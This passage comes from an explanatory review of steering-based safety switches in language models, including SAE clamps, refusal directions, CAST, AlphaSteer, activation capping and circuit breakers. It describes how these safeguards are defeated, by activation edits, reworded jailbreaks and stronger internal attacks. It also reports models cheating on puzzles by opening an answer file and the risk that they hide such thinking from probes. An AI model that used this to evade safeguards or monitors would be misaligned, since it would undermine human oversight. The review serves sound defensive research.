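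A single neuron is also unlikely to correspond to anything as broad as harm. Cammarata finds that larger models have narrower neurons, such as one for feeling vindicated when a cheap purchase works better than an expensive one. He expects deception to consist of many smaller parts whose details matter for safety. A switch built from neurons would therefore probably have to control many of them, and its designers would have to test them together.

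## If the feature stays suppressed, is the behaviour gone?

A behaviour can return while its feature stays suppressed, because a model can often produce the behaviour from other parts of its activations. Researchers have restored nearly every behaviour that a clamp had stopped, without turning the clamp off. But they did this by editing activations, which a user can't do, so it is less clear how often a reworded request would have the same effect.

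### Handles and bottlenecks

A switch that lowers a harm feature works reliably only if the model cannot produce the harmful output without that feature. It isn't enough for the feature to influence the output. A switch that raises a refusal feature works reliably only if the model never gives a harmful answer while that feature is high.

The activation (4, 2, 1) can illustrate the difference. As before, the SAE has features for the first two numbers, and the third belongs to the reconstruction error. Suppose that harmful output appears whenever

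0.5x₁ + 0.25x₂ + x₃ > 2

The table shows this score for three wordings of the same request, before and after a switch clamps feature 1 to zero.

| Wording | Activation | Score | After the clamp | Score | Harmful output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2, 1) | 3.5 | (0, 2, 1) | 1.5 | No |
| Reworded, larger error | (4, 2, 2) | 4.5 | (0, 2, 2) | 2.5 | Yes |
| Reworded, more of feature 2 | (4, 5, 1) | 4.25 | (0, 5, 1) | 2.25 | Yes |

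In the original wording, feature 1 contributes 2 of the 3.5 points, and clamping it stops the harmful output. In the other two wordings, the harmful output returns even though feature 1 is at zero. A researcher who monitored only feature 1 would see the same value in all three cases.

Clamping feature 1 to −4 instead would lower each clamped score by another 2 points and stop all three. But it would also push the model into a state it rarely reaches. A wording that gave (4, 2, 4) would still score 2.5.

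Whether a feature counts as a bottleneck depends on which ways of restoring the behaviour we consider. An operator needs to know whether any request can restore it while the feature stays suppressed. Cui and colleagues set a stricter standard, which also requires that no small change to the activations can restore it.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

Sometimes turning a feature off doesn't affect the behaviour. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to stop two small Gemma models from answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To exclude lucky guesses, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. For Gemma-2B, this left 172 of 1,273 questions.

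One clamped feature was active on text about natural selection and also on the correct option of a question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

| Value of the feature | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with the correct option still above 99% |
| −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | The model begins to favour a wrong option |
| −18 to −20 | The wrong option rises above 99% |

The feature's highest natural value on the biology questions was about 10.9, and changing the answer required a negative value almost twice that size. The model could evidently answer without the feature, and the large negative value worked by outweighing whatever else supported the correct option. The side effects were small in this case, partly because the clamp acted only on tokens where the feature was already active. Accuracy on unrelated questions didn't fall at any value down to −30.

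With the feature clamped, the model chose a particular wrong option almost every time, whereas a model that no longer knew the answer would have to guess. The result also depended on the order of the options. For this question, the clamp produced a wrong answer in 19 of the 24 orders, about as many as guessing would produce. Across other features and questions, the number of orders with a wrong answer ranged from 2 to 24. In the worst case, the model still answered correctly in 22 orders, so an operator who had tested only one of the two orders that gave a wrong answer would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

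Farrell and colleagues also checked whether the direction of the feature mattered. They used the biology features as triggers but pushed along the directions of randomly chosen features. In Gemma-2-2B, this suppressed far fewer answers than pushing along the biology features' own directions. In the older Gemma-2B, the random directions worked about as well, which suggests that the switch in that model mostly detected biology and then disrupted the model's processing.

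Clamping 10 to 20 features together suppressed a large share of the answers in Gemma-2-2B. It reduced accuracy on unrelated questions more than an existing method that retrains the model to forget, but it disturbed ordinary text less. Retraining doesn't completely remove the knowledge either. Farrell and colleagues cite earlier work that restored much of it by projecting out a single direction.

The SAE method leaves the knowledge in the model's weights. Farrell and colleagues thought the method might still be useful when people can reach a model only through its developer's interface, where they can't turn the clamp off. Research on this use has continued with *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025), whose title makes a more favourable claim, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

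### Restoring a suppressed behaviour

Cui and colleagues tested whether a behaviour can return after a clamp has suppressed it. They used only cases in which the unclamped model showed the behaviour and the clamp stopped it. For each case, they searched for a small additional change to the activations that would restore the behaviour. They kept the clamp on and the model's weights unchanged, and designed the search to leave the clamped features at or near their fixed values.

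| Test | What the clamp had suppressed | Restored |
|---|---|---|
| Category information | A probe's ability to detect a category, such as a person's profession | 75% on average |
| Hazardous biology | The correct multiple-choice answer | 90 of 91 |
| Name completion | The right choice between two names in a sentence | 37 of 37 |
| Refusal switch, AdvBench | A reply without a refusal | 23 of 24 |
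| Refusal switch, HarmBench | A reply without a refusal | 43 of 43 |

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests. In the tests on these two collections, the switch held refusal features high in several layers of Gemma-2B, so "restored" behaviour means that the model answers without refusing. The biology test used the kind of clamp that Farrell and colleagues developed.

In the biology test, the clamped features didn't change. In the refusal tests, they changed by an average of 13% on AdvBench and 11% on HarmBench, almost entirely downwards. To test whether this slight weakening of the switch explained the result, Cui and colleagues divided each change into parts and applied the parts separately to the AdvBench cases.

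| Part of the change applied | Refusal disappeared | Reply resembled the original |
|---|---|---|
| The whole change | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| The part in the reconstruction error | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |
| The part in unclamped features | 2 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| The part in clamped features | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In the refusal test, the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't describe was enough to undo the switch. Weakening the clamped features restored none of the suppressed behaviour by itself. The unclamped features contributed very little, even though SAE features often overlap. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes SAEs that divide one direction among several features, each active in a different context. In standard SAEs, 26% of the ten most dominant features belonged to a redundant pair of this kind.

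That doesn't mean the unclamped model represented its harmful answer in the reconstruction error. An activation in Gemma-2B has about 2,000 numbers, but an SAE describes it with relatively few active features, so most small changes to the activation will barely affect the reconstruction and will fall mainly in the error. The search also avoided changing the clamped features. The result does show that a designer can't treat the error as harmless noise.

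Clamping more features didn't prevent the recovery. In separate tests on AdvBench, Cui and colleagues increased the number of clamped refusal features from 5 to 61.

| Features clamped | Refusal disappeared | Reply resembled the original |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| 20 | 42 of 45 | 31 of 45 |
| 40 | 61 of 62 | 23 of 62 |
| 61 | 64 of 64 | 8 of 64 |

With 61 features clamped, the model rarely returned to its original answer, but Cui and colleagues attribute this to the damage such a broad clamp does to the model. When 30 or more features were clamped, they also counted some broken replies as successful suppression, so the rows for 40 and 61 aren't fully comparable with the others.

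### How strong is the evidence?

The refusal results come from only 24 of the 520 AdvBench prompts. The clamp produced refusals on 203, but for most of these the unclamped model had already refused or shown signs of caution, so there was no harmful answer to restore. Excluding those prompts is reasonable, but it leaves a wide margin of error, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for 23 of 24. The switch was also fairly weak, since by the researchers' own automatic detector it left more than half of the harmful prompts without a refusal. A stronger switch might be harder to undo.

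The automatic detector looked for typical refusal phrases, but a reply without them isn't always harmful. Only 15 of the 24 restored replies on AdvBench, and 19 of 43 on HarmBench, resembled what the unclamped model had written. A second automatic check classed four of the 24 AdvBench replies as partial refusals and one as a full refusal or broken text. Cui and colleagues had not yet finished a check by human readers, and they don't report harm scores. The switch's refusals almost always disappeared, but the replies resembled the original answers in only about half of the cases.

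In the biology figure of 90 out of 91, Cui and colleagues counted each order of the answer options as a separate case, so the 91 cases could come from as few as four questions.

A larger gap is that the experiment had no control. The search in the biology test was aimed at the correct option, so the added change could have supplied the answer instead of uncovering knowledge the model still had. Neural networks can react strongly to small changes chosen for the purpose, and the changes here were small (about 5% as long as the activations on HarmBench). A control would aim the same search at something the unclamped model never produced, such as a particular wrong option. If that worked just as often, the experiment would show only that activations are easy to manipulate, and perhaps no switch could pass the test.

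The results are still enough to reject the claim that these clamped features were complete bottlenecks by Cui and colleagues' standard. Under that standard, no small change can restore the behaviour, so one clear exception disproves the claim and the small samples hardly matter. Without the control, though, we can't tell whether the clamp only hid the original behaviour or the search created a new way to produce it.

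### Later layers can compensate

Independent research suggests that models can produce the same behaviour in more than one way. For example, later layers may compensate for something removed earlier. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements, such as which sport an athlete played. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output from other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

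When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the final score by about 3.

This kind of self-repair could weaken a switch that lowers a harm feature at one layer, because later layers might partly restore what the switch suppressed. However, McGrath and colleagues removed the output of whole attention layers and studied factual recall rather than harmful requests. They left open whether self-repair also happens when individual features are suppressed.

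*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other even when nobody intervenes. The study compared what each layer adds to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not oppose each other in this way.

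When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer's output counteracted it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output instead pointed in the same direction as what was removed, especially early in the model. Patrawala and colleagues warn that such extreme edits create states that don't occur in normal use, and that the second effect may have a different cause.

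The next layer doesn't treat all directions alike. If it responds to a small push along some direction with λ times that push, the total change afterwards is

(1 + λ) × push

In Llama 3.1 8B, many of the directions that the previous layer used most had a λ near −1, so the next layer would erase a push along them. Others had a λ near 0.5, which turns a push of 4 into one of 6. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the erasure may be why steering often needs high strengths, and that designers could look for directions the next layer doesn't change. They didn't test either idea on a steered model. The effect was absent in Microsoft's Phi models, so it can't explain why O'Brien and colleagues needed strong clamps in Phi-3 Mini.

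### Refusal along several directions

Refusal seems to have several partly separate components. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched directly for directions that control refusal instead of averaging over prompts. In every model they tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that still controlled refusal when mixed in any positive proportions. Some mixtures worked much less well than others, particularly in the larger sets.

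Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. When the researchers removed one direction, a perpendicular one also weakened in later layers. They defined a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing either direction leaves the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. They still found several directions that met this condition and affected refusal. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the usual single direction.

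This is good evidence that refusal has more than one component. However, Wollschläger and colleagues trained all the directions to produce the same target replies, so some may be different ways of acting on the same mechanism.

When refusal depends on several components, it can be easier to break than to guarantee. Suppose a model refuses when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 5, and both components are normally 3 for a harmful request. Removing either one lowers the sum to 3, and the model answers. Now suppose a switch holds r₁ at 4. The model refuses the plain request because the sum is 7. But a disguised version that lowers r₂ to 0.5 brings the sum down to 4.5, so the model answers even though the switch still holds r₁ at 4.

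A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that removing the direction for safety refusals almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests. But the model still declined 30% to 50% of other requests it was meant to decline, such as those that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. Some of the variety in refusal therefore comes from different reasons for refusing, not from several ways of producing the same safety refusal. Removing a direction built from all the kinds of refusal suppressed refusal much more broadly.

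In one case, a single feature seems to be mostly responsible for refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) splits the refusal direction into seven SAE features, most of them for polite, hesitant or official language. Only one carried the causal effect, by producing the word that opens the refusal. A different feature best distinguished refusals from wrong answers, so a search based on activity alone would have ranked that one first. A feature like the causal one allows very precise intervention, but it is a bottleneck for refusal only if suppressing it also leaves the model unable to refuse with a different opening word.

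### Could a prompt have the same effect?

Cui and colleagues edited activations directly, whereas a user can only write text. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under stated assumptions, almost surely no prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates. Roughly, text is made of separate tokens, so prompts reach only separate points in activation space, and steering nearly always moves the activations to a point between them. The researchers also illustrate this in three widely used models, and warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a model is vulnerable to prompts.

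The proof concerns exact copies of a state, but an attacker needs only the same kind of output. In the example with (4, 2, 1), a push might raise the third number to 1.63 after the clamp, but a prompt only has to raise it above 1.5 to produce the harmful output. Mishra and colleagues' result means we can't use Cui and colleagues' experiments to estimate how often prompts defeat a switch, but it doesn't rule out that they can.

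Cui and colleagues also tried adding adjustable numbers after the prompt, which is closer to what a user controls but still isn't text. This removed refusals too, but moved the clamped features much further. It may therefore be harder to restore the behaviour through the input without disturbing those features.

Text in a prompt can weaken at least some of the relevant directions. Wollschläger and colleagues added optimised text to harmful requests, which greatly weakened one of the independent refusal directions. About 36% of these prompts produced harmful answers, close to the rate when the researchers removed the direction directly. However, the model had no safety switch. The text was also optimised to make the model agree to the request, so the weaker direction may not have been the only cause of the harmful answers.

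The most direct evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues' attacks on Phi-3 Mini. Some succeeded while the refusal feature was held at 12, so fixing the feature at that value did not always prevent harmful output.

Monitoring activations may not reveal such failures. According to Cui and colleagues' summary, Bailey and colleagues found in 2024 that harmful behaviour can persist while activation monitors detect nothing. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report what happened inside the model during the successful attacks. Recording the activations in a test like theirs, and measuring how much of the change fell in the reconstruction error, would help show whether prompts defeat a clamp the way Cui and colleagues did by hand.

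## Do better-designed switches fix these failures?

Newer designs each reduce some of these failures, but none removes them all. Some switches act only when a prompt looks harmful, others compute a different push for each prompt, and other methods change the model's weights during training. The clearest improvement is on harmless prompts, and the main remaining weakness is new kinds of attack.

### Conditional steering

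Conditional steering is meant to prevent over-refusal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a version called CAST, which reads its trigger from the model's own activations instead of using a separate classifier. It has a refusal vector v and a condition vector c, which they built by comparing harmful and harmless prompts. The switch adds v only if the activation passes a threshold θ:

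h′ = h + αv if s(h) > θ, otherwise h′ = h

Here s(h) is a cosine similarity that measures how closely the activation lines up with c. An automatic search chooses the layer and the threshold that best separate the training prompts, and whether the switch turns on above or below that threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the switch turns on when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

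Lee and colleagues built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and the same number of ordinary instructions. They then tested the switch on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that they hadn't used to build it. The table shows refusal rates without and with the switch in three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
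| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

At these rates, Hermes 2 Pro's d′, which measures how well a model tells harmful prompts from harmless ones, rises from 1.5 to 2.9. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped refusal features without a trigger, d′ stayed the same or fell. But the Hermes 2 Pro test was easier. Most of its harmless prompts were everyday instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, so a trigger that responded only to alarming words could have done well.

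*AlphaSteer* tested CAST on seven kinds of jailbreak in three newer models. CAST raised the share of attacks resisted from 48% to 81% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 21% to 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 25% to 73% in Gemma-2-9B. Against one hand-written jailbreak, Qwen resisted 25% of attempts with or without CAST, as would happen if CAST's trigger never fired.

With CAST on, all three models also scored 0% on two sets of maths problems. The *AlphaSteer* researchers think the trigger mistook the problems for harmful prompts. They were testing a competitor's method, and a developer who saw these scores would presumably adjust the threshold. Still, the results suggest that a trigger can miss jailbreaks and fire on harmless text in the same model.

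The trigger also limits how much protection a conditional switch can give. If it fires on a share t of harmful prompts, and the model refuses a share u of the others unaided, then

highest possible refusal rate = t + (1 − t)u

With t at 60% and u at 10%, the model can refuse at most 64% of harmful prompts.

Lee and colleagues also reversed the condition, so that the model refuses everything outside one permitted subject. This worked on four categories they had left out when building the switch: gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware. An operator of a health assistant could therefore block harms that nobody had listed in advance. The method worked better when the permitted subject was clearly different from the others. It can't be used for a general assistant, and it doesn't stop harmful requests within the permitted subject.

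### A push that vanishes on harmless prompts

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It multiplies each activation by a learned matrix Δ to compute the push:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ sets the strength. The researchers record activations from many harmless prompts and put them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b. They then require that

ΔH_b = 0

Multiplying any of the recorded harmless activations by Δ gives zero, so the switch leaves those activations unchanged. In linear algebra terms, the rows of Δ lie in the null space of H_b. Within this constraint, the researchers choose Δ so that harmful activations produce a push close to the refusal vector r.

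For example, suppose the third number in an activation is always 0 for the recorded harmless prompts and 1 for the harmful ones. A matrix that multiplies r by the third number meets both requirements. The table shows what it does to five made-up prompts.

| Prompt | Activation | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless | (4, 2, 0) | 0 |
| Plain harmful | (3, 1, 1) | r |
| Harmful, with harmless material added | (7, 3, 1) | r |
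| Harmful, in a new disguise | (3, 2, 0.1) | 0.1r |
| Harmless, of an unfamiliar kind | (2, 1, 1) | r |

Adding harmless material doesn't weaken the push, because the added part contributes zero. The switch fails on the last two prompts. The disguise greatly reduces the third number, so the model hardly moves towards refusal. The unfamiliar harmless prompt has a third number of 1, so the switch pushes the model towards refusal as hard as it would for a harmful prompt.

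In a real model, harmless activations usually vary at least slightly in every direction, so no useful matrix would satisfy the constraint exactly. The researchers ignore the directions in which harmless activations vary least, so the push on harmless prompts is only close to zero.

The AlphaSteer paper compares its method with a fixed refusal vector on seven kinds of attack. It also measures usefulness as the average of four scores: one for answers to safe prompts that sound alarming, one for the quality of general replies, and two for accuracy on separate sets of maths problems.

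| Model | Attacks resisted: unsteered, fixed vector, AlphaSteer | Usefulness: unsteered, fixed vector, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48%, 100%, 92% | 67, 29, 67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21%, 100%, 97% | 78, 20, 76 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25%, 99%, 98% | 64, 2, 62 |

AlphaSteer kept most of the fixed vector's protection with almost none of its side effects. Its weakest result was in Llama, where it stopped 63% of encoded requests.

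Chen and colleagues found that AlphaSteer gives much less protection against families of attack left out of its training. We would expect this if new attacks resemble the disguised prompt in the example. *AlphaSteer* also notes that it is unknown how well the method works in larger models or in models trained to reason at length.

### Activation capping

Activation capping is designed for another problem, in which a model gradually stops behaving like an assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of three models as they played 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the models' normal replies. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely a model keeps to its usual persona.

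In simulated conversations, activations stayed in the normal range when users asked for help with coding or writing, but moved away from it when users discussed emotional problems or questioned the model about its own consciousness. Harmful replies were more common when activations had moved away from the Assistant end.

Activation capping sets a minimum τ for the component along this axis, v:

h′ = h − v · min(v·h − τ, 0)

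If τ is 5 and v has length one, an activation with a component of 3 gets a push of 2, which raises the component to 5. An activation with a component of 7 gets no push, because the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0.

The switch probably makes frequent small changes to harmless text in ordinary use. Lu and colleagues set τ close to the average component for ordinary Assistant replies, so many of those replies must fall below it and trigger the switch.

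Lu and colleagues tested capping in Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most models in this field. They had to cap several layers at once to get a useful effect, and capping 8 layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama worked best. On 1,100 role-play jailbreaks, the best settings reduced the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence didn't fall overall, and some rose slightly.

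The 60% is a relative reduction. Before capping, the jailbreaks produced harmful replies 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so roughly 26% to 35% would probably still succeed. Lu and colleagues also chose the best settings using the same tests that produced these results, which may inflate the figures.

They also replayed several long conversations with the switch on. Without it, Qwen encouraged a simulated user's delusions about AI, and Llama encouraged another to consider suicide. With it, Qwen expressed appropriate doubt, and Llama recognised the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. This is promising, because other switches lost some of their effect in long conversations. But they tested only a few examples, and they kept the simulated user's messages the same even when the model's replies changed.

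A model's position on the axis also correlates only moderately with its rate of harmful replies (between 0.39 and 0.52). For example, the characters "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies. Capping might therefore do little against an attack that leaves the model in its usual persona. It could also make the model worse at harmless role-play, which the four benchmarks don't measure.

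### Choosing better examples for the vector

Some steering vectors are weak because of the examples used to build them. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) changed only the text and token positions they took activations from. Average steering success in three models ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. The best vectors came from the last token of the prompt, and the worst came from averaging over replies that already showed the desired behaviour.

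Refusal was one of four kinds of behaviour in the study. The study tested the steered models on ordinary questions, so steering towards refusal succeeded when a model refused a harmless request. The results may help a designer build a stronger refusal vector, but they don't show how to limit it to harmful prompts.

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) suggest building the steering vector from the examples that originally taught the model to refuse. They compared seven safety datasets, including three used to train Tülu-3-8B. They scored each dataset by the share of prompts on which steering could change the model's response, averaged over making it answer harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones.

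| Source of the vector | Used to train Tülu? | Score in Tülu-3-8B | Score in Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, left out of training | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, used in training | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

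Bodin and colleagues conclude that steering is stronger when it uses a model's own training data, but their scores don't support this very clearly. The best dataset was part of Tülu's training, but HH-RLHF, which wasn't, scored higher than the other two datasets that were. The two parts of CoCoNot scored almost the same. The datasets also ranked similarly in Llama, which isn't known to have been trained on any of them, so their quality may matter more than whether the model was trained on them.

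The scores also count a prompt as a success if any tested strength changes the response, so a switch with one fixed strength would probably have less effect.

### Disrupting harmful activations through training

Training can change a model's weights so that the activations needed for a harmful reply no longer form. An operator then has no switch to turn up or down, and every safety and usefulness score applies to the same model. An early method of this kind, called circuit breakers, comes from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. They trained small additions to the weights using two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. Training reduced the sum of two penalties:

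harmful text: max(0, cos(h_old, h_new))

harmless text: length of (h_old − h_new)

Here h_old and h_new are the original and new models' activations on the same text. The first penalty is zero when the two are at right angles. For example, if the original activation is (4, 2, 1), a new activation of (1, −2, 0) has no penalty, because 4 × 1 + 2 × (−2) + 1 × 0 = 0. When the activations are at right angles, the later layers no longer receive the information needed to continue a harmful reply. The second penalty keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

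Zou and colleagues removed the user's request from some of the harmful text, leaving only the harmful reply. The disruption should then depend on what the model is writing rather than on how users ask for it, so the method might still work when users reword their requests.

Across ten tests, including unfamiliar attacks and requests in several languages, the average rate of harmful replies fell from 38% to 4% in Llama-3-8B and from 77% to 10% in Mistral-7B. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. The harmless training text included XSTest, so XSTest can't independently test over-refusal in these models.

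Zou and colleagues tested their Llama model with an attack that changes the lists of numbers the model computes from the prompt's tokens, which gives an attacker more freedom than writing text. The attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, later made a few simple changes to this kind of attack and succeeded every time. Someone who can only write text couldn't make this attack, but its success shows that the training hadn't removed the model's ability to produce harmful output. Cui and colleagues similarly found that behaviour can survive a clamp.

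*AlphaSteer* also tested its own versions of circuit breakers, which resisted 70% to 87% of attacks. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 81% to 48% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96% to 17% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 79% to 73% in Gemma-2-9B. Zou and colleagues had tuned their method for different models, so poor tuning may explain part of the loss. The results still suggest that a developer can't assume the side effects will be small in a new model.

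### Using internal signals as a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire announced a method in November 2026 that lowers the reward when a probe detects unwanted activity inside the model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes the same kind of experiment. Models solved number puzzles and were instructed not to open an accessible file that contained the answer.

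With ordinary training, the models learned to open the file almost every time. Filtering the training data to exclude attempts that involved cheating didn't reliably prevent this. With the penalty, cheating fell to nearly zero. When the researchers gave the same models 512 chess puzzles, the penalised ones cheated at most 0.4% of the time, compared with 99% for a model trained without the penalty.

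The penalised models solved 48% to 60% of the chess puzzles honestly when the training signal came from their own activations, and 71% when it came from a frozen copy of the original model. The penalty therefore worked on a task that wasn't part of training. But Booth reports that the test models were about 1/300 the size of the most advanced systems. The main experiments were also about cheating, so they are only indirect evidence about harmful replies to users.

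The main objection is that training may hide the unwanted behaviour from the probe instead of removing it. The forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* describes the standard fear that a model will learn to have the same bad thoughts in a form the probe can't detect. Developers would then also lose the probe as a warning system. Thomas Fel, a researcher on the Goodfire paper, told Booth that recalibrating the probe could let it detect a shifted pattern again. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, from an earlier project, reports that a probe used in training to reduce hallucinations still worked as a monitor afterwards.

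*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that the danger depends on whether the model has another way to earn the reward. If the only way to do well is to evade the probe, training will push hard towards evasion. If an acceptable solution is available, the probe only has to be harder to evade than that solution is to find. In the number puzzles, the model could earn the reward by solving them honestly. For harmful requests, it could earn the reward by refusing, if training rewards refusals enough. The post expresses more concern about methods that keep retraining the probe as the model changes.

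### How do the designs compare?

| Design | Failure addressed | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional steering | Over-refusal | Many more refusals of harmful prompts, with at most 2.2 points more on harmless ones in the three models shown | The trigger can miss jailbreaks and fire on harmless text |
| AlphaSteer | Over-refusal and lost abilities | 92–98% of attacks resisted, with usefulness down by less than 2 points | Weak against kinds of attack missing from its training |
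| Activation capping | Drift away from the Assistant persona | Nearly 60% fewer harmful replies under role-play | About a quarter to a third of role-play attacks probably still work |
| Better source examples | Weak steering vectors | Average steering success between 0.20 and 0.48, depending on the source | No evidence of better judgement about what to refuse |
| Circuit breakers | Attacks that get past refusal | Average attack success down to 4–10% | A stronger attack on the model's internals always succeeded, and maths scores fell sharply in two models |
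| Internal signals as a reward | Cheating that ordinary training encourages | Cheating close to zero, even on a new task | Little evidence on harmful requests, and the behaviour may become invisible to the probe |

None of these designs has convincing results on all three of reworded requests, unfamiliar prompts and side effects. Lee and colleagues' main tests used new prompts from the same sources as the old ones. Lu and colleagues tested both safety and usefulness, but used only role-play attacks. Two separate studies tested AlphaSteer on different models; one measured side effects and the other tried new families of attack.

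Circuit breakers came closest to fixing these failures, because Zou and colleagues tested the same trained models on rewritten requests, other languages, unfamiliar attacks and general benchmarks. But the later tests cast doubt on both the protection and the claim that the side effects are small. CC-Delta, which has some of the broadest results among switches that act at run time, gave only modest protection when the loss of usefulness had to stay small. The usefulness tests for these designs mostly measure knowledge, maths and instruction-following, so they could miss changes like the increases in sycophancy and political bias that Siu and colleagues found with other kinds of steering.

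## How do switches compare with prompting, training and classifiers?

Instead of using a switch, a developer can put a safety instruction in the prompt, train the model further, or have a classifier check each exchange. In a large 2025 comparison, prompting and training steered models far better than SAE features did. Newer steering methods have narrowed the gap, but the internal safeguards that large AI developers say they use on their own models read activations without changing them.

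### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 ways of steering Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B towards a concept. It tested two layers in each model, with 500 concepts per layer drawn from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features and their labels. Most methods could learn each concept from 144 short examples, half of which contained it.

The first task was detection, in which a method had to distinguish texts that contained a concept from texts that did not. Some of the texts without the concept used a related word in another sense, such as a text about a savings bank when the concept was river banks.

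In the second task, the model answered ordinary instructions while the method tried to work the concept into the reply. The model might have to explain how to bake bread, for example, and also bring in the Golden Gate Bridge. A judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

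A perfect reply scores 2, and a zero on any of the three measures makes the whole score zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose a strength for each concept and five others to measure the score. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, light training that edits activations | – | 0.741 |
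| LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Steering with SAE features worked much less well than prompting or training. The score for prompting rose from about 0.71 in the 2B model to 1.07 in the 9B model, while SAE features scored about 0.16 to 0.17 in both. The larger model probably follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not clamping features.

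The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing SAE features by how well they detected the examples also improved detection but not steering. A direction that detects a concept well can therefore be a poor way to control it.

A baseline that only counted words scored 0.914 on detection, so many of the texts must have contained telltale words. The detection scores therefore make every method look somewhat better than it is, and they are weak evidence of how well the methods detect harmful requests that avoid such words.

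### Have later methods closed the gap?

Wu and colleagues attributed part of the SAEs' poor result to the feature labels, which often describe individual words instead of broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this explanation in *Steering LLMs?* by relabelling features in Gemma-2-9B. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on others. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches that also seemed likely to affect the model's output.

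On several forums, these features steered about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, which would be a score of roughly 0.6. Prompting still did better, partly because it also improved with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen say AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues chose a strength for each concept, so the way strengths were chosen probably doesn't explain the improvement. In Jørgensen and Hansen's tests, 100 random features with their original Neuronpedia labels still did about as badly as in AxBench.

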